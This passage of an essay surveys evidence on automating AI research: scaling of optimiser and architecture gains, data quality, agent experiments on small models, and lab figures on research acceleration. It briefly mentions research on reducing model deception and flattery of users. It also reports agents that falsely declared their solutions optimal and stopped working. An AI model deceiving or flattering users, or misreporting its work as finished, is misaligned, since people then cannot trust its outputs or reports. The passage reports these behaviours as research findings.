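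Researchers still dispute whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinkage to settings that weren't adjusted for model size. When they used a formula to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) as the models grew, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged. They add that such studies easily disagree because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in compute.

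Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) have since found a partial remedy, described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW with this rule, compared with about 10% without it. In the 72-billion-parameter test in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW while processing twice as much text per update. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that its new optimiser had a shrinking advantage over AdamW with one setting at 0.75 and a growing advantage with that setting at 0.85.

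A gain that shrinks may therefore need only better settings. Finding them requires repeating the comparison at several sizes with many combinations of settings, and agents are well suited to such tedious work. But better settings may not make Muon the better choice by every measure. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, continued training their models on new tasks after pretraining. An agent that looked only at pretraining loss would have chosen Muon, but once the models had seen enough text in pretraining, those trained with AdamW did better on the new tasks. Larger models reached this point with less text per parameter.

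Gains that shrink at larger scale are the best evidence against automating research. But they occur in human work as well as in AutoML, so they count more against small-scale testing in general than against agents.

### Gains that stay the same

When Gundlach and colleagues restored the Transformer's original components, α fell from 0.093 to 0.089. This implies the modern version's advantage grows by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, which they treat as close enough to constant. AdamW's advantage over the simplest optimiser also looked constant, at least in networks this small.

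A constant gain is the easiest kind for an agent to find, because one small experiment is enough to measure it. Those who think the Bitter Lesson counts against automating AI research can argue only that such gains are too small to matter, and past results give them some support. The four component replacements that researchers made after 2017 were among the most widely adopted changes of their time, and together they gave a gain of 1.33 times. Agents that only repeated this work would add little to compute growth of four- or fivefold a year, even if they finished in a month what had taken people six years.

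However, the record of human discoveries is weak evidence about how many constant gains remain, because people tried relatively few ideas and could not test all the combinations. Experiments with agents are a more direct way to find out.

### Gains that grow with compute

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is the main example of a gain that grows with compute. Mixture of experts may be another, although Gundlach and colleagues counted its gain as a constant factor of 2. Tillman cites two studies with much higher estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One study estimates a factor of 7 for models trained with 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 for models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with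 compute.

When an algorithm's gains grow with compute, it makes little sense to ask whether discovery or compute matters more. If a laboratory using Transformers multiplies its compute by ten, the fitted curves imply a gain equivalent to multiplying an LSTM's compute by 24. A factor of ten comes from the growth in compute, and the remaining factor of 2.4 requires both the extra compute and the Transformer. The growth in compute therefore makes the discovery more valuable. But agents with a fixed supply of chips would not get the factor of 2.4, so gains that grow with compute do not support the hope that clever software could replace compute.

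Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale may also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small models and better in large ones, so that nobody would learn of its value without a big experiment. Their own work suggests that the Transformer did not need one. All the final training runs took three days on eight GPUs of a type introduced in 2017, and the difference in scaling slope was plain, so an agent with a modest budget could have found it.

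The benefit of switching to Chinchilla's advice would have been harder to spot. By the paper's formula, following it instead of Kaplan's gives a gain of a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That factor falls to almost exactly 1 at a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP, then rises to 3.7 at the 2023 level. A researcher who tested only the lower part of that range would have seen the gain shrinking and given up on it. Comparing several small models is a good precaution, but it cannot guarantee that a trend will continue.

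Tillman points out that scale partly offsets this, because a discovery whose gain grows with compute becomes harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor could hardly overlook the improvement. More compute would therefore make up for some lack of judgement in the agents, as well as allowing more experiments.

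He is undecided about what agents could achieve if compute stopped growing. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than the headline estimates, which suggests that future progress would be slow too. But each new level of compute may make a new set of algorithms worth using, and an unexplored set could contain more improvements than the old ones did. In that case the past would be a poor guide, and a laboratory that automated its research after several more years of compute growth might find many improvements.

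### Better training data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic progress". He thinks most of it comes from better data, a view discussed in a forum post titled *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*. Epoch AI agrees that data probably accounts for most of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the newer model should be a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs and very different training data. Developers once used web pages much as they found them, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text written by models or paid experts.

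The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a typical published model design and a typical public collection of text, then trained different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year), while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year).

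Again the gains did not multiply. Changing data and design together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the effects of data and design as mostly independent, but they mean that the effects add up in benchmark points, which are a different measure from gains in compute.

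*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar split with a rough calculation. Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, while the original cost about $43,000. The author divides this 600-fold saving into factors of perhaps 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

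Patel and Han give several reasons to expect data to contribute less in large models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can absorb almost any text, and strict filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Tillman cites, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues mention a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Better designs, meanwhile, may be worth more than 3.7, because many of them made it possible to train large models at all, a benefit that can't be measured by testing small models.

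If data has mattered this much, research agents can look for improvements in data as well as in network designs and optimisers. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. One of the datasets Patel and Han used was already built partly automatically, using a trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. This fits Sutton's advice in that it uses learning to choose the data.

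Filters chosen on small models may not suit large ones. The agents would also eventually run out of better subsets to find, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same web archive.

Making new data is more promising but less well measured. Some of the largest reductions in compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the teacher first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without necessarily producing new ones. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, and they say that pretraining progress will stall if synthetic text adds little.

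Laboratories also spend billions of dollars on questions, worked examples and practice tasks from doctors, scientists and other experts. Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", in a passage Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. This is the part of data work that Sutton's lesson most clearly counts against. Agents could reduce the need for expert data where a program can check the answer. For instance, they can write a programming task and its tests, and use them for reinforcement learning without asking an expert. Epoch AI thinks progress from data may depend less on growth in training compute than progress from new network designs has, but notes that gains from data could also vary with scale.

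When a program cannot check the work, new data may have to come from people doing their jobs, which takes time no matter how many agents a laboratory has. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that models will need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow automated AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Machine-learning research is less prone to these shortages than most jobs, because every experiment an agent runs produces a record of what it tried and a score.

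## Experiments in which agents improve model training

In 2026 researchers began to test directly what agents can discover, mostly on small language models. The experiments bear on whether agents' discoveries also work in larger models, whether agents beat conventional search programs with the same compute, and whether better language models gain more from extra compute, as a general method should.

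### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known experiment is Karpathy's. For two days in March 2026, his agent repeated its five-minute loop on a 12-layer language model. Kahn reports that it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, which Karpathy then added to a 24-layer model. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026), all of them improved the larger model too. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is a 1.12-fold gain, the same as the hypothetical agents made each month, and it averages about 0.6% per change.

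Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, and the agent found several things he had missed. The code normalised the numbers that attention compares without applying a multiplier, so attention spread too thinly over the text. One group of weights had no regularisation, a restraint that stops a network from fitting its training text too closely. The agent also found better starting weights and better settings for the optimiser.

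The leaderboard for nanochat, the project the agent was working on, gives a rough idea of how fast ordinary development was before autoresearch. In the week to 5 February, a slightly different network, 8-bit arithmetic and a larger batch (the amount of text processed per update) cut training time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, a 1.10-fold speedup. The agent achieved a similar speedup in two days, on code that had become harder to improve.

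Karpathy had dismissed the critics who called this AutoML, but he conceded more in a thread on the forum Hacker News, *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). He called the comparison with hyperparameter tuning "wrong and short-sighted", but admitted that without more specific instructions the agent tended to do something very similar. He had even considered naming the program "autotune". Another user replied that a properly set up conventional search program would have found the vast majority of the changes much faster.

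Karpathy responded with a second round, in which he told the agent to take ideas from modded-nanogpt, a public project for training a small GPT-2 quickly. The agent tuned the network and wrote new parts for it, and training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The parts that helped included a "smear gate", which mixes each word with the one before it, and an extra connection between layers. A program that only adjusts settings could not have added these, but people had already invented them, so the agent's contribution was adapting them to different code and testing them.

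### Longer training and larger models

The 24-layer model is still tiny by current standards, and the five-minute limit favours changes that improve results quickly. According to the autoresearch notes, the program finds the best model for one type of computer within that limit, so results from different machines are not comparable.

The developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud GPUs, gave Anthropic's Claude Code 16 GPUs and let it run autoresearch for eight hours. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were H200s, which complete about 9% more training steps in five minutes. On the H100s, letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak sometimes worked better than letting it fall to 5%, but on the H200s it consistently worked worse. So 9% more training was enough to reverse a result. The agent noticed the difference in speed by itself, and began to screen ideas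 on H100s and confirm the best ones on H200s.

The same agent halved the batch size, because smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. On the nanochat leaderboard, where training takes hours, one of the February records came from raising the batch size to a million tokens.

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a larger increase in training time. They asked agents to make a language model with 50 million parameters more efficient in nine ways, such as reaching a required quality sooner or with less text. Each trial lasted at most ten minutes. They then retrained six of the winning programs for an hour alongside the starting program. After 30 minutes, one of the six had used 43% less text to reach a quality that the starting program needed almost 48 minutes to match. But by the end of the hour, the starting program had overtaken all six.

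The main cause seems to be the learning-rate schedule. In one program the learning rate fell to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning. A researcher could fix that with one edit, and the program's other changes might still be useful. But before using an agent's program in a longer run, someone has to work out which parts of it depend on the length of training.

Individual ideas held up better than whole programs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the earlier discoveries and let it select, alter and combine them, this time with an hour of training for each trial. The resulting model reached a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original model, which was the same size and used the same amount of computation. They did not compare this result with that of an agent that had searched for as long without the library, so the earlier discoveries may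 account for only part of the gain.

In alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, agents have also found training methods that work on larger models. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

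That comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against one day of human work. A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the gap to a frontier model. Still, this result and Karpathy's together make it hard to argue that nothing agents find on small models is useful on larger ones.

### Agents against conventional search programs

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether older methods deserve Karpathy's low opinion of them. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every search three times. The older methods could vary only the 14 settings extracted from the code. One such method, TPE, divides past trials into good and bad and proposes settings that resemble the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, tracks a best estimate for all the settings, a range to explore around it, and which settings work well together.

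The scores below are in bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code, for comparison | | 0.991 |
| Agent using an open model with 27 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using the same open model | Any training code | 0.9814 |
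| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random choice. It settled early on a small region and hardly left it. Agents that could edit the code did much better, but Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the best conventional program. But the difference was only 0.0002, and repeated searches with either method varied by about ten times as much, so it is fairer to call this a tie.

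A tie is disappointing for an agent that can rewrite the whole training program. The comparison also excludes the time and money spent running the language model. However, these agents could not search the internet or read papers, which Karpathy had named among the advantages of his own agents. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since then.

The best method combined CMA-ES with a language model. In 30% of the trials, CMA-ES passed its proposal and records to the language model, which could override the proposal and nearly always did. In one case the language model replaced batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 with 64 and 131,072, which suit a GPU better, and chose a form of attention that needs less memory. CMA-ES starts without such information. However, it is better at keeping track of hundreds of results, and when the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of the decisions, the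 score was worse than with CMA-ES alone.

The outcome was very different in *Auto-Research Arena*, where TPE did worse than all six agents using Claude Opus 5 on each of the nine tasks, with 100 experiments per task. For example, TPE cut the starting program's GPU memory use from 44 gibibytes to 5.9, while the agents cut it to between 0.4 and 1.6. TPE reduced the number of parameters from 50 million to 26 million, and the agents reduced it to between 13 and 18 million.

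The agents managed this with changes that were not on TPE's list. To save parameters, some stored a single block of weights and applied it eight times in a row, with small learned adjustments for each pass. This resembles the looped Transformer, which other researchers were studying at the time. Chen and colleagues count 32 distinct findings, many close to published work, although the agents often implemented them differently.

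Such large savings were possible partly because nobody had tried to make the starting program small or efficient, and the rules allowed predictions slightly worse than the starting program's. The savings may not carry over to bigger models. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, ALBERT, which also reuses the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew. Several agents also did worse than TPE on individual tasks when they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the language model.

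The two studies are consistent with each other. Once people have tuned a program well and most of what remains is adjusting settings, conventional search does as well as an agent at lower cost. Agents do much better when an improvement needs code outside the search space that people defined. That supports the view that human-designed search spaces limited AutoML, at least on tasks of this size.

### Choosing which experiments to run

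In SkyPilot's test, Claude cost about $9 to devise the experiments and the GPUs cost about $260 to run them, nearly 30 times as much. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* why this gap grows as more agents are added. A chip can process many agents' text in one batch, whereas each experiment needs a machine to itself for as long as it runs. The case against automating research predicts this shortage of machines for experiments, which favors agents that can tell in advance which experiments are worth running.

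Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta measured the size of that advantage in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). Their agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Normally it wrote one new program at a time and ran it. In a modified version, it wrote 15, and a language model chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A further version ran small pilot experiments before choosing. A score of 1 means matching the best published result.

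| How the agent chose its next experiment | Average score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.684 |
| A language model compared the candidates | 0.711 |
| A language model compared them after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best, ignoring the extra cost | 0.748 |

Both kinds of selection matched the original agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours, so choosing better experiments had the same effect as about 1.6 times the experimental compute. The pilots slowed the agent down at first, because their running time counted towards the 24 hours, but by the end the agent had gained more from them than it had lost.

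The last row shows the most that judgement could add here. An agent that always knew which of its 15 candidates would score best on its own checks would have gained only 0.064, and selection with pilots already achieved 70% of that. To improve much further, the agent would need better candidates or more compute. This limit applies only to choosing one step at a time. A researcher with good judgement might also see that a whole line of work is hopeless, or accept a poor result now for a better one later.

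Records of past experiments improve these choices more than a stronger language model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours, and asked language models to predict the results of other experiments. They scored each model on how well its predicted ranking agreed with the real one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For experiments on one small language model, 13 predictors scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without the records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so even the weakest predictor with records beat the strongest without them. Telling one of the models to reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

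This is encouraging for automated research, because agents produce such records whenever they run experiments. Wang and colleagues gave the records to an agent that could run only 24 experiments, and its best improvement was 15.8% larger than without them. Records from other models made the best improvement 11.6% larger, so some of the knowledge carries over.

But records can also mislead. Variants of the optimiser Muon had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical program that relied on similar past cases predicted that one would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made nanochat worse by 0.036, because nanochat was already using Muon. Claude Opus 5, given a description of nanochat but no records, used its general knowledge to predict that the variant would make nanochat worse by 0.035.

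### Better models and longer runs

Extra computation for a research agent can go into training a better language model or into letting the agent work for longer.

On Karpathy's task, better models helped only when the agent could edit the code. Ferreira and colleagues found that an agent with this freedom scored 0.9910 with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, 0.9814 with one of 27 billion and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6 (lower is better). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, scoring 0.9826, slightly worse than the 27-billion-parameter model. When the agent could change only the 14 settings, the small model and the 27-billion-parameter model did equally badly. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's argument, since a restriction imposed by people kept the larger model from helping.

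Longer runs bring diminishing returns. SkyPilot's agent improved its score by 0.022 in its first 200 experiments and by only 0.007 in the next 500. The last 200 or so improved it by less than 0.0001 each. Some of the later progress may have come from the hardware rather than from better code, because identical code scored about 0.005 better on the H200s, which the agent increasingly relied on for its best results.

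Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined whether better models get more from a longer run. They used records of ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, some of which ran for 12 hours, and fitted the formula

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*ᴬ · (*τ*/*τ*₀)^*κ*.

Here *q* is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, *τ* is the time spent and *τ*₀ is the time of the first measurement. *A* sets the starting score and *κ* sets how quickly it grows. If *κ* is 0.5, doubling the time raises a score of 40% to about 49%, but a score of 80% only to 85%, because there is less room for improvement.

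Zheng and colleagues estimated *A* and *κ* for each model from its results on 29 other benchmarks. Two models could start with similar scores and then diverge, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics. In systems and software engineering, models that were good at software benchmarks tended to finish with high scores, whereas models that were good at scientific reasoning tended to keep improving. How much a longer run helps therefore depends on the model, but not on a single quality that rises with every release. These patterns are tentative because each category had only four or five models. The formula predicted later scores to within about 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points for assuming no further progress.

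Average scores rose throughout, but fewer and fewer models were improving. On a typical task, 83% of the models improved in the first interval and only 48% in the last. Zheng and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping a run when further progress looked unlikely. It saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by only 2% to 3%.

In some long runs, agents stop doing research. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents with a budget of a billion tokens for speeding up a GPU program. The agents made their last improvement after using 231 million tokens. They then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they ran nothing. Restarting them did not help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

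Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to take the agents' memory away from them. Their scaffold works like this:

1. An ordinary program stores every solution and its score, and writes a summary.
2. A new "advisor" agent reads the summary and assigns a different experiment to each "worker".
3. New worker agents carry out the experiments. Each sees only its own task, code and latest result.
4. The program scores the work and adds it to the store, and all the agents start afresh.

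On a task of making a small program use fewer processor cycles, the new scaffold matched the best rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens. On four large programming projects, it was behind the best rival after a quarter of the budget but ahead on all four at the end. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also found that restarting agents from the best solution so far delayed the plateau, so forgetting seems to help. However, Zhang and colleagues ran each method only once in most comparisons, because a run can cost thousands of dollars, and none of their tasks involved training a model.

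These results weaken the argument that agents are themselves a general method. More computation helps them, but with a poor scaffold the gains can stop completely. People have also applied the bitter lesson to the separate question of whether the scaffold will always matter so much.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

A scaffold contains its designer's ideas about how to organise research. If the bitter lesson applies to scaffolds, these ideas should help weak models and become unnecessary as models improve. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the programmer Zmiev (2026) is sure that this has happened in software development. "For every AI workflow we define, the next model makes it useless," he writes, and he lists the models that in his view made each technique obsolete, from carefully worded prompts to teams of agents with fixed roles. He makes an exception for people who use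 small models. His essay reports one user's experience, but it agrees with some of the experiments on model training.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote what experienced engineers know about training language models into a scaffold for agents. The scaffold contained instructions on how to prepare data, which training software to use and how to record results. The agents had ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a benchmark.

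| Language model directing the work | Score without the scaffold | Score with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1 | 19.6 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.2 | 26.9 | 16% |

GPT-5.4, the stronger model, gained less from the scaffold, as the bitter lesson predicts, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. It did better without the scaffold than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with it. In a test on one of the raw models, removing the part of the scaffold that dealt with training lowered GPT-5.4's score from 32.6 to 20.2, which was worse than its score with no scaffold. All these scores are far below the 51.1 that the raw models' own developers achieved with much larger resources.

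*Auto-Research Arena* compared six scaffolds. The simplest, Sequential Search, makes one change at a time and keeps it if it helps, much as Karpathy's program does. It came second with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each time ahead of a scaffold that maintains a tree of hypotheses. GEAR, which evolves a population of candidates, came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth with Opus 5. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, when it ran only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. An elaborate scaffold may therefore suit one model but do poorly with another, so a simple one is safer.

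The choice of scaffold can still save a lot of compute. Four scaffolds, all using Opus 5, cut the time needed to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to 270, but one took 12 experiments to get there and another took 99. A laboratory that compared only the final results would miss this difference.

Zhang and colleagues' scaffold is harder to reconcile with Zmiev's view, because it brought large savings even with the strong models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scaffold contains almost nothing about its subject and only controls what each agent remembers and which tasks it does. AutoTrainess, by contrast, is full of advice about training language models, which a better model may already know. The benefits of Zhang and colleagues' scaffold also grew with the token budget. Letting workers see more than their own task added 5 to 11 processor cycles to the result in runs of 100 million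 tokens, but 224 cycles in a run of a billion. General methods behave this way, so Sutton's lesson gives no reason to expect better models to make the scaffold useless, though they might make it unnecessary by learning to manage their own memory.

### Research without a quick score

Karpathy believes that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", and nearly all these experiments use such a measure. His training program was 630 lines long, and he acknowledges that the code for a frontier model is vastly larger and more complex. More importantly, a person had already decided what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults such as deception partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors, where no benchmark can confirm that a method has worked.

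Fast experiments also make the measure less reliable, because an agent that compares 700 changes on the same held-out text will keep some that scored better only by chance. Users in the Hacker News thread suspected autoresearch of "industrialized overfitting" to one model, dataset and chip. Karpathy's changes also worked on a 24-layer model, which is evidence against that in his case. But if agents run experiments a hundred times faster than people can, people will also have to create trustworthy new tests faster.

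Agents face different difficulties when they do a whole project, from the first idea to a finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute is not the bottleneck in such projects. An automated reviewer was not reliable alone, and reviewers who also inspected the material behind the papers found three types of failure. For now, this is evidence against the claim that agents' main problem will be a shortage of chips, since more chips would not correct careless work.

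A task that can be scored quickly can still lead to a major discovery. The Transformer's first success was in translation, which a program can score in minutes. But the experiments on small models cannot easily separate discovery from recall. Agents were trained on text about looped Transformers and Muon, and Karpathy's second round succeeded by borrowing from other people's code. Asking agents to improve on the LSTM would prove little now, because every language model's training data describes the Transformer, which replaced it.

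A fairer test uses an innovation too recent for the agents to have read about. In Owen and Bye's comparison, which comes close to this, agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human innovation. Based on this early evidence, Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

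## Laboratory reports and economic models of research limited by computing power

AI laboratories use agents on much larger models than those in the public experiments, and several have published figures on how much research the agents now do. But these laboratories were also adding chips, so the figures do not show how much of their progress came from the agents. Economists have instead modelled what extra research labour can achieve when compute is scarce.

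### Figures from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

In an early result, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its language-model agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel, the low-level code for one operation on a chip, that Google uses to train its Gemini models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the saving at 1% of training time, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth provides the same gain in just over two days.

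Savings of this kind also have a low limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. They add that improving one part of a system helps less and less if the other parts stay the same. If two processes each take half of the training time and agents can improve only one, doubling its speed makes training 1.33 times as fast. Even an infinite speed-up of that process would make training only twice as fast.

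In September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings.

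This estimate measures who leads the work rather than what it achieves. If Claude took over a task that occupies many people but rarely leads to a better model, its share would jump but progress would hardly change. Other Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite have similar limits. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but coding is only part of research. A comparison of research decisions is more relevant to a shortage of compute. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

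Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence of the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

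*Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's most detailed account, reports that agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked until June, but by mid-August were putting in 3.1 working days for each one a person worked. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

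People still do most of the steering at OpenAI. Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### Agents and chips arriving together

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with their use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over this period.

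Suppose a laboratory quadruples its chips, gives agents to every researcher, and finds that its researchers run four times as many experiments. If they already had more ideas than their chips could test, the new chips could explain the entire increase. If they had been too busy to write the code for so many experiments, the increase also required the agents. The laboratory's figures would be the same in both cases. Comparing laboratories hardly helps, since one that can afford many agents can usually afford many chips.

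In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns, creating something close to an experiment. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips, so total use hardly changed. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as the case against automating AI research predicts. But OpenAI measured only chip use, and didn't measure how much researchers learned from the substitute experiments.

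The most thorough attempt to separate the causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central benchmark estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

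An unusually large increase in training compute could have produced such a jump, as Todd suggested about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice.

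This is the best evidence from any laboratory that AI can speed up research by more than growth in training compute would, but it isn't evidence that agents can do the research alone. According to a summary by the website Globaia, most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Ruling out training compute as the cause also doesn't rule out experimental compute, which might have grown faster too.

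Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August Anthropic had told the public its research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on such voluntary and patchy releases.

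A laboratory could settle much of this by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and suggest using AI labour to reduce its cost. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Without such data, economists have to infer the answer from how companies spend their money.

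### Elasticity of substitution

How much a shortage of experimental compute would slow agents down depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input to research can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which this number stays the same however much of each input a company has, called a constant-elasticity production function. If *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity, then with equal weights on the two inputs the research effort *F* is

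*F* = (½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

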